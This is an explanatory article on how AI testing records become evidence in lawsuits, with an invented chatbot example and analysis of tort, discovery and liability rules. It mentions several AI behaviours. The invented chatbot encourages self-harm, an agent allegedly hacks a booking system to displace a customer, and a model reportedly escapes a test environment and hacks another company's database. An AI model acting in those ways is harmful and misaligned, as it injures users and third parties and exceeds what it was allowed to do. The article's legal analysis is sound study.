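# AI Model Testing and the Legal Liability Created by Documented Failures

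## How a model test becomes evidence in court

AI model testing means examining an AI system, before and after its release, to find out what it can do and how it fails. Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce new text, and the chatbots and software agents that companies build on them. Developers cannot predict how such a model will behave by reading its code, so they learn about it largely by trying it out.

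Every test of a model can leave a record. If the model later harms someone, that record may show a court that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway. This gives companies a reason to test less, write less down or publish less. Some people who study the question think liability discourages testing, while others think a company takes the greater legal risk by failing to test. Proposals for lawmakers include protecting test results from use in court and making testing and disclosure compulsory.

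### Tests and their records

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including things its developer doesn't want it to do, such as helping with a cyberattack. The tester gives the model a fixed list of tasks, scores the answers and reports a success rate. The test leaves a log of every prompt and answer, the scores, and a note of the model version and settings used.

Red teaming is less orderly. People or other programs try to make the system fail, changing their approach as they learn what works. They leave transcripts, notes, severity ratings and entries in the software engineers use to track ordinary bugs. A juror who would learn little from a benchmark score can readily understand a transcript.

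In a bias test, the tester gives the model the same request many times, changing only a detail such as a job applicant's name or sex, and compares the answers. This produces a table of outcomes by group, similar in form to the statistics that a plaintiff in a discrimination case would otherwise have to assemble. Monitoring after release produces records of real use, including worrying conversations flagged by automated filters, complaints, and staff incident reports. The dates on these records can help a court determine when the company learned of a problem.

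Test records are summarised several times before any of the material reaches the public. Engineers condense logs of what the model wrote into spreadsheets, researchers condense the spreadsheets into memos for the people who decide on a release, and the developer may then publish a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. These summaries leave out detail and add opinion, such as a researcher's view in a memo that the behaviour is dangerous and that the company ought to fix it.

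### An invented finding

Suppose a company is preparing to release a chatbot (the example and its figures are fictitious). Its testers pose as a person in distress in 2,000 short conversations, and the chatbot responds well every time. They then try 400 long conversations, and the chatbot encourages self-harm in 12 (3%). Engineers build a filter that detects and interrupts such exchanges, which reduces the count to 2 in 400. Those two are a residual failure, meaning one that remains after a developer has found it and done what it can to fix it. The filter also interrupts many harmless conversations about grief and illness.

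A safety researcher sets all this out in a memo to the head of product and recommends delaying the release by a month to tune the filter. The head of product replies that the chatbot will ship on schedule and the next version will include the filter. Six weeks after the release, a user dies following a long conversation with the chatbot, and the family sues.

### What the family has to prove

The suit falls under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let injured people claim compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that these rules already apply to AI developers, because everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. Breach of that duty is negligence. California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), says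 that people are negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. Courts weigh how foreseeable the risk was, how serious the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguard would have been, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

The test log is first relevant to foreseeability, which concerns whether a reasonable organisation could have expected the kind of harm that occurred. A developer might argue that no one could have predicted what a partly random system would write to a particular user. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's autonomy can obscure the foreseeability and intent on which older doctrines depend. They propose that courts instead examine the system's own features, using its safety architecture as a proxy for its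 makers' standard of care. In the chatbot case, the log provides more direct evidence, because it recorded the same kind of harm twelve times on the company's own machines. That evidence is not conclusive, since Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and note that judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair. They also expect developers' public acknowledgements of a risk to support a finding that it was foreseeable, so a candid system card can help establish foreseeability without any discovery.

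The memo goes further because it shows actual knowledge, meaning what the organisation in fact knew. A log that no employee ever opened is weak proof of actual knowledge but better proof of constructive knowledge, meaning what the law treats an organisation as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. Either kind is enough for many claims. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), a plaintiff claiming negligent failure to warn must show, among other things, that the maker "knew or reasonably should have known" of the danger. New Mexico's guidance addresses ignorance more directly. According to the commentary in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13 1410 NMRA* (2025), makers should have at least the technical knowledge of other responsible manufacturers, and ordinary care includes knowing enough to make sound judgments about testing.

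The family could also sue under product liability, a set of special rules for those who make and sell products. The standard definition, which Open Casebook reproduces from an influential restatement of American law, covers three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a warning defect if it lacks adequate instructions or warnings, and a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks. The memo helps the family argue that there was a design defect, and this use of it depends little on what the company knew. The engineers built and measured the alternative design, so their experiment is the family's best evidence that a fix was workable. The company can respond that the filter also cut short harmless conversations.

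A failure-to-warn claim can also proceed under strict liability, without proof of carelessness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires that the risk was known, or knowable in light of generally accepted scientific knowledge. Its notes cite a California Supreme Court decision that holds every maker to the knowledge of an expert in the field, whatever the maker itself knew. This rule limits an AI developer's ability to plead ignorance but doesn't eliminate it. Any expert knows that chatbots can respond badly to people in distress, but only someone who has tested a particular chatbot would know, for example, that it fails in 3% of long conversations and in none of 2,000 short ones. The more specific a danger is to one model, the more a plaintiff depends on the developer's own findings.

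Whether a chatbot counts as a product is less certain. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. A year later a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming an intense bond with a chatbot on the Character.AI platform. According to AI Frontiers, her claims included product liability and negligence.

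A maker can be negligent if it learns of a defect after release and fails to recall or repair the product, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025). Recalling a car is slow and expensive, but the company in the example runs its chatbot on its own servers and could switch on the filter for every user in an afternoon. If a monitoring report reached staff in the fourth week, the company would have few excuses for still having the filter off in the sixth.

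None of these records shows that the chatbot caused this death. Van der Merwe and colleagues list causation among the hardest things to prove against an AI developer. To prove it, the family needs the user's conversation with the chatbot, and perhaps evidence that the filter would have caught that conversation.

### How the memo comes out

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. *Rule 26*, a copy of the federal rule kept by the electronic evidence standards body EDRM, says discovery covers "any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to any party's claim or defense". The request must also be proportional to the needs of the case, and judges consider, among other things, which side has access to the information. That factor favours the family, because only the developer holds the test logs.

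A company does not have to hand over the memo unless asked. Each side must disclose without a request the material it may use to support its own case, according to the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. The family's lawyers therefore have to request the memo, typically by asking for all documents about self-harm testing, which will include chat messages and email as well as formal reports. They can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and a judge can penalise it for deleting them.

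The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications made to obtain legal advice out of discovery. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers, but it does not protect the underlying facts. It would not cover the researcher's memo, because the memo went to the head of product to inform a decision about a release. Copying in a lawyer would not change that purpose.

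Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. The memo may therefore have its effect in settlement negotiations, where both sides estimate how a jury would respond to it.

### What a jury can do with it

The memo helps the family win compensation, but it has a greater effect on punitive damages, which a court awards beyond compensation to punish conduct such as knowingly ignoring a danger. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025) lists despicable conduct in "knowing disregard" of others' safety as one ground for such an award. The company must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. The plaintiff must prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for compensation. The plaintiff must also tie the conduct to an officer, a director or a managing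 agent, meaning an employee whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy.

It therefore matters who read the memo. If it had gone no further than the researcher's immediate supervisor, the family would have a case for compensation but a much weaker one for punitive damages. The reply from the head of product shows that someone with authority had seen the test results, had a fix available and decided to put it off.

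The closest real parallel is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which the California Court of Appeal reviewed a verdict over a Ford Pinto that caught fire when another car struck it from behind. The fire killed the driver and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford had crash-tested prototypes and two production cars, and the fuel tanks ruptured at 21 miles per hour, so the design could not meet a proposed federal standard of 20. Modified vehicles passed Ford's tests. The possible repairs cost from $1.80 to $9.95 a car, and a $15.30 package would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit the Pinto. The test results went up the chain of command, and managers discussed a report on the savings from deferring the fixes. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in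 punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the lower figure on the ground that "through the results of the crash tests Ford knew" of the danger.

Lawyers for the invented chatbot's maker would stress that it differs from the Pinto in the probability of injury. Ford complained that a loosely worded instruction would let a jury condemn almost any design decision, since a safer alternative nearly always exists. The California Court of Appeal agreed that jurors should consider the probability of injury, not its mere possibility. A chatbot that fails in 3% of long conversations with distressed people will probably not harm any given user, but if it has 100,000 such conversations a month, the company should expect about 3,000 failures a month. The instruction on knowing disregard does not specify whether jurors should consider the risk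 to one user or the total number of failures. The court's reasoning favours the total, because it held against Ford that its conduct had endangered thousands of buyers. California has since made punitive damages harder to obtain. The judges in *Grimshaw* refused to require clear and convincing evidence, but jurors must now have it to award such damages.

A damaging record usually shows that the developer found a danger and did not act on it. If the company had waited a month and shipped the filter, the same memo would show that it looked for a danger, found it and removed most of it. The two remaining failures in 400 would then be something to warn users about.

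The incentive to avoid records comes from the difference in what a plaintiff must prove to win each kind of damages. A plaintiff can often win compensation by proving what the company should have known, which doesn't require a memo. To win punitive damages for knowing disregard, the plaintiff must prove what someone in authority actually knew. The absence of a record therefore gives a company limited protection against compensatory damages and much more against punitive damages.

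### Where European procedure differs

Courts in most of continental Europe have no equivalent of American discovery, and claimants have traditionally had to find their own evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive partly changes this. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) reports that the directive covers software and AI, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) applies it to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person can ask a national court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes that the court may order disclosure only where it is necessary and proportionate and where confidentiality is assured. If the manufacturer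 refuses, the court will presume the product defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes this rule as a powerful incentive to cooperate.

The directive does not require proof of fault, and European courts seldom award punitive damages, so the memo would matter there as evidence of a defect and hardly at all as evidence of a guilty mind. The presumption against a manufacturer that withholds evidence applies only to evidence that exists, so a company that never ran the long conversations has no results to withhold. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that do depend on fault but then withdrew it, so those claims remain under national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation.

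American records can still reach a European courtroom, because a US statute lets parties to foreign proceedings ask an American court for evidence. Privilege can also be narrower in Europe. In EU competition investigations, for example, it does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers.

### Five ways to avoid a damaging record

A company has several ways to try to keep the chatbot memo from reaching a jury, and they differ in what the company ends up knowing.

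A company can choose not to test. If nobody tries long conversations with distressed users, nobody learns of the 3% failure rate, and no manager can knowingly disregard it. The company could still be liable for what it should have known, and courts in many states recognise a duty to test. The failure also stays in the product, where a user may be the first to discover it.

Narrow testing produces reassuring records. The company in the example could have stopped after 2,000 short conversations with no failures, and its record would have been accurate and looked thorough. Small samples have a similar effect. If 3% of long conversations fail, a team that runs only 20 of them has a 54% chance of seeing no failures. Every tester has to leave something out, so unless the messages in which staff decided the scope survive, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether they limited it to avoid bad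 news or to stay within a budget.

A company that tests its model through lawyers still knows what the tests found and has a written account of it. Counsel commissions the work and receives the results as the basis for legal advice, and the company claims privilege over the memo. It cannot claim privilege over what the chatbot did, and the family's lawyers can still ask the researcher about that under oath. Routine safety testing is unlikely to qualify for the privilege, because a developer would do it with or without a lawsuit in view. Courts also withdraw the privilege under the crime-fraud exception, as a judge in Washington, D.C., did with legal advice about research at Meta. Secrecy may also keep the findings from the engineers who could repair the model. Some reformers would prefer an audit privilege, which would protect voluntary self-examination directly.

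A company can also test without writing results down. The researcher could describe the twelve conversations to the head of product in a meeting instead of writing a memo. This is harder than it sounds with software, because test programs keep logs by default and someone has to switch them off. The people involved can also still testify. In *Grimshaw*, Harley Copp, the former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified about conversations, beginning in late 1968 or early 1969, in which two engineers complained to him that management would not pay for design changes. Without written results, the company also has no record of its own, so the team that tests the next version will have no figure to compare with the 3%.

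If a company records a failure without publishing it, its engineers can still use the internal memo, but the system card either omits the finding or reduces it to a general remark about sensitive topics. This gives the company no protection in discovery. It makes a lawsuit less likely to begin, because families, journalists and outside researchers do not know what to ask about, and it keeps the finding from other developers whose chatbots may fail in the same way. If the system card also claimed that the chatbot handles distress safely, the family's lawyers could compare that claim with the memo and argue that the company had misled its users as well as endangered them.

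## The view that liability discourages testing

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation." They argue that the AI companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable, and that the same warnings can expose them to punitive damages. They imagine a plaintiff's lawyer reading a jury the public warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and then pointing out that both companies sold the technology anyway. They expect the companies' chief lawyers to push hard for less candour and consider this rational.

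They also report a counterargument that defence lawyers are bound to use, which is that the companies often warned of dangers and took pains to protect users. A jury could take those warnings as a sign of care, depending, as with the invented chatbot's memo, on what the company did about the danger.

VandeHei and Allen are making a prediction, and they name no company whose lawyers have acted this way. Their argument is also more about what companies say and write than what they test. If a lawyer softens a memo, the researcher still knows what they found, and the engineers can still act on it. Extending the argument from candour to testing requires a further assumption that a company may do better not to look for a problem if the finding would be dangerous to hold and expensive to act on.

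### Choosing ignorance about toxic products

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American courts had made it rational for chemical manufacturers not to study the long-term effects of their products. To win in court, someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific research linking the two. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, and if it doesn't, usually nobody does. By 1987 the US government had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated, and each study took roughly six to eight years.

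A manufacturer that did no research could therefore generally avoid liability, while one that did might supply the proof that plaintiffs lacked. The courts offered no reliable immunity even to a manufacturer with an exemplary testing programme. Regulators also discouraged testing, because a company that volunteered a bad result could expect them to demand more tests or restrict its product, while a company with nothing to report was likely to be left alone. Wagner (2004) later made a similar case against existing laws more broadly, adding that when the stakes are high, companies will pay to discredit public research that suggests they are causing harm.

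Wagner's main evidence is how little testing manufacturers did. More than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. She also cites a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The study found enough information to at least partly assess the health hazards of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which regulators required companies to test, but of only about 10% of unregulated chemicals.

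These figures are good evidence that the threat of lawsuits did not produce much testing on its own, but weaker evidence that it discouraged testing, because manufacturers had other reasons not to test. Research is expensive, bad results put customers off, and a manager who saves money by skipping research may have changed jobs before anyone falls ill. Wagner discusses such pressures and holds the courts' rules only partly responsible. The figures also do not follow one company before and after its research reached a courtroom, as the history of Meta's research on its users does.

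Wagner's argument is also limited to latent harms, which appear long after exposure and could have many causes. She notes that it may not hold for harms that appear immediately, or for rare diseases that doctors can trace to a single substance, because causation is then much easier to establish. Many harms blamed on AI systems are more visible in this way. A family can often read the chatbot's messages on the user's phone. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer would not need the developer's research to know that something had gone wrong.

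Other AI harms look more like Wagner's. If a hiring model marks down older applicants, each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Comparing thousands of decisions would reveal the pattern, but the companies that build and use the model hold the data. A developer that never runs the comparison can therefore reasonably hope that nobody else will.

### An illustrative calculation

This example, with illustrative figures, shows how a company can lose by running a test that would benefit everyone else. A developer is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of containing a serious failure, which would cause $50 million of harm. A test costing $1 million would reveal any such failure. The engineers cannot repair the failure unless they find it.

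If the developer never tested for the failure, courts hold it liable 30% of the time. In the remaining cases, the victims do not trace the harm to the model or cannot prove that the developer should have foreseen it. If the developer knew of the failure, courts hold it liable 90% of the time because of its own documents, and the jury awards triple damages. Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since Ford ended up owing about 2.4 times the compensation in *Grimshaw*.

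The calculation compares expected costs, which are possible costs multiplied by their probabilities. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a 10% chance of owing $100,000, which a party indifferent to risk treats as equivalent to a certain payment of $10,000.

Suppose first that a full repair is possible and costs $20 million. If the developer doesn't test, it expects to pay 20% × 30% × $50 million, or $3 million. If it tests and repairs any failure it finds, it expects to pay $1 million + 20% × $20 million, or $5 million, so it saves $2 million by not testing. For society, which bears all the harm, the expected cost is $10 million without the test and $5 million with it. Society's total excludes damages because they only move money from the developer to the victims.

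Even if the test were free, running it would leave the developer worse off, with $4 million in expected repairs instead of $3 million in expected damages. Free information does not normally hurt a decision-maker, who can ignore it, but here knowing about a failure increases what the developer would owe if it left the failure alone. Leaving an existing failure unrepaired would cost an expected $15 million if the developer had never tested, and $135 million if it knew. Wagner notes that toxicity research can likewise have a negative value to the firm that obtains it.

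Now suppose that the only available repair costs $4 million and halves the harm, leaving $25 million. This repair is much cheaper, but it makes testing far less attractive to the developer, who would know about the remaining failure. Testing now costs the developer $1 million + 20% × ($4 million + 90% × 3 × $25 million), or $15.3 million. Of that, $13.5 million is damages for harm that the engineers could not remove. Society still gains from the test, because its expected cost falls from $10 million to $6.8 million.

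| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $3m | $10m |
| Test, with a full repair for $20m | $5m | $5m |
| Test, with a partial repair for $4m | $15.3m | $6.8m |

Partial repair describes AI models better. Ford could have made the Pinto much safer with a few cheap parts, but a language model has no equivalent part to replace. Engineers can train it further or add a filter, and either method usually makes a failure rarer without eliminating it. Stricter filters also interrupt more harmless conversations, so developers accept some remaining failures. The invented chatbot still failed occasionally after its repair, and it might fail more often with users whose phrasing the testers never tried.

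Better testing leaves a developer with a longer list of residual failures, even though its model is no more dangerous than that of a developer that tested less. If courts treat every failure on the list as a danger the company knowingly accepted, the most careful developer faces the most liability.

### Which liability rules reward testing

Whether liability discourages testing depends on the rule courts apply. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) compares several liability rules. In its model, as Goeschl and Pfrommer summarise it in *Learning by Negligence* (2015), a potential injurer does not know whether an activity is risky but can find out at a fixed cost, for instance through extra laboratory tests, before deciding how much care to take.

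Strict liability gives the right incentive both to test and to take care. Because injurers pay for all the harm they cause, their costs equal society's, and they do best by minimising the total. In the example, a developer that always paid full compensation, and never more, would expect to pay $10 million without the test. With the test, it would expect to pay $5 million for the full repair and $6.8 million for the partial one, so it would test in both cases.

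Two versions of negligence also preserve the incentive to test. Under what Goeschl and Pfrommer call a "complete" negligence rule, the injurer is liable for falling short in either knowledge or care, so skipping a worthwhile test is itself a ground for liability. Under an "optimal knowledge" rule, the court holds the injurer to the precautions that would have been right for someone who had learned everything worth learning. A developer that skipped a worthwhile test and left the failure in place would be liable under both rules.

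Shavell found that two other versions of negligence create the wrong incentives. One judges care by what the injurer actually knew. Under this rule, a developer that does not know of a failure cannot be found careless for leaving it in place. It has no reason to test, because it avoids liability by staying ignorant.

Under the other faulty version, courts judge care by the true state of the world, including facts that nobody had a good reason to look for, which can lead to too much testing. In a separate 1992 paper on legal advice, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can give people too much incentive to acquire information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether. In the partial repair example, a developer that did not test would expect to pay $10 million under a perfectly enforced hindsight rule, while one that tested and made the repair would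 owe nothing for the remaining harm. A developer would therefore be willing to pay up to $9.2 million for a test that is worth only $4.2 million to society.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

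In principle, American negligence law resembles the versions that give developers a reason to test, since for many claims it is enough that the developer should have known of the danger (constructive knowledge). But this is hard to prove. To show what a reasonable test would have found, the plaintiff has to reconstruct a test that the developer never ran, on a model that the developer may since have changed or withdrawn. If most plaintiffs cannot do this, the developer's liability depends in practice on what it actually knew, and negligence law gives it no reason to test.

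Fines can create the same problem. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can investigate a new product's harms before release and a regulator that can act only afterwards. The paper includes AI among the technologies it covers. The regulator needs proof of harm to impose a fine. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that reveals harm gains nothing and pays a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products, and a firm might want to reveal the harm to avoid a ban. But the regulator then sets the maximum fine, which leaves the firm no profit.

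In both situations, the rules that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after release give the firm no reason to investigate beforehand. The authors conclude that encouraging firms to investigate means accepting some less efficient decisions by the regulator, such as banning a product without proof when the expected harm is small, or limiting fines when it is large.

### The assumptions behind the result

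Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, point out that Shavell's favourable result for strict liability applies to injurers who are indifferent to risk and have no insurance. Real companies may not meet these conditions. Insurance makes it more attractive not to test. A developer that buys cover before testing pays a premium for the average model, whereas one that tests first may learn that its model is dangerous and have to pay more. A cautious company may therefore prefer to insure without testing, because its premium is then certain. Insurers can restore part of the incentive to test by charging more at renewal to companies with a record of claims. A company that could not pay the damages at all would have even less reason to test.

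The example also assumes that the test is conclusive and that its results stay private until a lawsuit. According to Figueroa and colleagues, later research found that strict liability can be inefficient when firms may not obtain definitive evidence. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee studies harm that nobody can discover until it has injured some consumers. Even under strict liability with ordinary compensation, the seller has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. It also has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can fix or drop the product before the public notices the harm. Lee finds that immunity for such harm would remove both distortions.

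Some dangers appear only when many people use a product, so laboratory testing cannot reveal them. Goeschl and Pfrommer argue that in such cases a well-designed negligence rule can do better than strict liability, which may deter the early use from which everyone would learn about the risk. If a model's failures appear only in mass use, the developer's most important records come from monitoring after release.

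The $1 million price of the test does not include the cost of delay. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, firms competing for a whole market each investigate less than a monopolist would, because investigating weakens their position in the race. Total investigation can still be higher under competition, since several firms are investigating. A month's delay may well cost AI developers racing to release models more than the testing itself.

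The developer in the example releases its model whatever the test shows. It could instead withdraw a model that failed, avoiding liability but giving up the profit. Testing would then be worthwhile only if the model would have earned less than $10 million. Above that figure, a one-in-five chance of losing that profit costs more than the $2 million the developer would save on testing and damages. Leading AI models are worth far more than $10 million to their makers.

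Triple damages account for much of the $15.3 million, but the developer would avoid the test even without them. With ordinary compensation, testing and then making the partial repair would cost it $6.3 million, more than twice the cost of not testing. The result depends more on the assumption that the developer pays for the harm that remains after a reasonable repair. If it owed nothing for that harm, as under an ideal negligence rule, testing would cost it $1.8 million and it would test. It would break even if it expected to pay 24 cents for each dollar of remaining harm.

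VandeHei and Allen report a counterargument that could change the outcome here. A developer that found a failure, made the only repair available and warned users about the remaining problems has a good answer to the charge of knowing disregard. The plaintiff can reply that the developer could have not released the model. Courts have not yet settled how to treat residual failures in AI models, and a general counsel advising before they do may well plan for the worse outcome. Proposals to protect test results from use in court would also reduce the developer's expected liability payment.

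The remaining assumption is that the developer has a 30% chance of being held liable for a failure it never tested for. If that chance rose above 50%, the developer would test whenever a full repair was possible. A duty to test would raise the chance. With the partial repair, certain liability for an untested failure would still cost $10 million, less than the $15.3 million the developer expects to pay if it tests. It would then choose to test only if courts treated untested failures more harshly, or failures that remain after a repair more leniently, than the example assumes.

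## The view that failing to test is the greater legal risk

The developer in the worked example skipped its test because courts would hold it liable for an untested failure only 30% of the time. Lawyers who see failing to test as the greater legal risk think a company should expect a higher chance of liability. A court can treat the company as knowing what a reasonable test would have revealed, and a company that never tested has little evidence to show a jury that it was careful.

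The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, under a negligence rule, an AI company's general counsel can tell its leaders that matching or exceeding best practice in testing offers some protection against ruinous claims. This gives chief lawyers a reason to press for more testing, whereas VandeHei and Allen expect them to press for less candour.

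OpenAI already relies on this defence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI pleads "thorough testing", including tests concerning users' mental health, and cites a published scorecard. In the cases he found, AI developers sued over a model's dangerous behaviour all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to prove without records. None argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. But a pleading shows only what a company hopes to prove, and OpenAI's testing records may also show the jury how long the testing lasted.

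### The duty to test

The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) is a leading authority on what a manufacturer ought to find out about its products. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when he was disabled by asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos dust. He testified that he knew the dust was bad for him, but that he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. He also developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before the trial. None of the manufacturers he sued had warned insulation workers about the dust or tested how their products affected those workers.

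The manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger until about 1968. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, disagreed. It held that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert" and keep up with scientific discoveries. It added that a manufacturer "has a duty to test and inspect his product", must do research in proportion to the danger, and may not simply wait for others to warn of it. The court upheld a verdict that put Borel's damages at $79,436.

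Under this reasoning, a company gains nothing by not testing, because the court judges what was foreseeable as if the company had done its duty and tested. But in *Borel*, the companies could have learned of the danger by reading, so the jury did not have to infer what a missing test would have shown. Doctors had been describing asbestosis since the 1920s, and the manufacturers' own expert witness agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s. The court also limited the duty to warn to dangers that were reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable. The jury found none of the manufacturers grossly negligent, so they had to pay only compensation for the danger they should have known about.

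*Borel* therefore helps a plaintiff most when others have already made the danger public. After the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, no developer can plausibly say that it had no reason to test how its chatbot responds to distressed users. Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Every company that builds software agents now has notice of that risk. The rule is much harder to apply to a fault that only one model has.

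The California Supreme Court (2026) limited a related claim in a case against the drug company Gilead. The plaintiffs' argument depended on an allegedly safer drug that had not yet undergone large-scale clinical testing. The court found that, even if drug makers owe a general duty of care beyond selling products free of defects, an exception applied in those circumstances, because it was concerned about second-guessing companies while the evidence was still provisional. Judges may limit the exception to drugs, since AI developers do not work under the same system of clinical trials and approvals. If they extended it to AI, a developer with an idea for a safer design would have a reason not to test it.

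### Wilful blindness

Constructive knowledge rarely supports punitive damages, but the doctrine of wilful blindness could in some cases, because it treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine comes from criminal law, but the US Supreme Court applied it in a civil case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011, reproduced by FindLaw).

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied all but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the product carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent. The Court held that a jury could easily have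 found that Pentalpha had blinded itself. Pentalpha got a reassuring opinion by controlling what the lawyer saw, and a developer might get reassuring test results in a similar way by testing only short conversations.

Under the Court's test for wilful blindness, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk. It described wilful blindness as narrower than recklessness, which requires only that a person know of a substantial and unjustified risk.

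A developer that never thought of testing long conversations meets neither requirement. Suppose instead that the researcher had warned the head of product that the short tests were probably missing a serious problem, and the head of product had cancelled the long ones to avoid finding it. The family would have a good argument, but they would need the message cancelling the tests or a witness to the decision to support it. A company that cancels tests for this reason can still leave evidence of its motive.

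The developer in the worked example would probably not count as wilfully blind, because it put the chance of a serious failure at 20%, which few people would call a high probability. It might still be reckless, and an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan cites allows punitive damages for "reckless indifference to the rights of others". State judges deciding injury claims do not have to follow *Global-Tech*, because it interpreted a federal patent statute.

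### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence law

Many AI liability scholars would replace negligence with a stricter rule. Ramakrishnan defends negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build chatbots and agents on. Product liability mostly concerns things a company sells, but negligence's duty of reasonable care also applies when a model causes damage during internal use or when thieves steal a poorly guarded one. Negligence also lets courts consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer.

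His argument about incentives starts from disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion under the cautious plan and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to be cautious. Under negligence, a cautious company might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, and it might survive.

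Ramakrishnan would also make it easier to sue a developer that has no records. Under his proposal, a plaintiff could reach a jury by showing that the model malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already permit this kind of inference in some accident cases. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. It could do so with records of thorough testing but would struggle without them.

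He concedes that the same records can help plaintiffs, and thinks this discourages testing more in AI than in industries such as car making, where regulators also press companies to investigate risks. As one remedy, he suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they cause. He doubts that any change to liability law would be enough without regulation that applies before harm occurs.

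### A statutory duty to test

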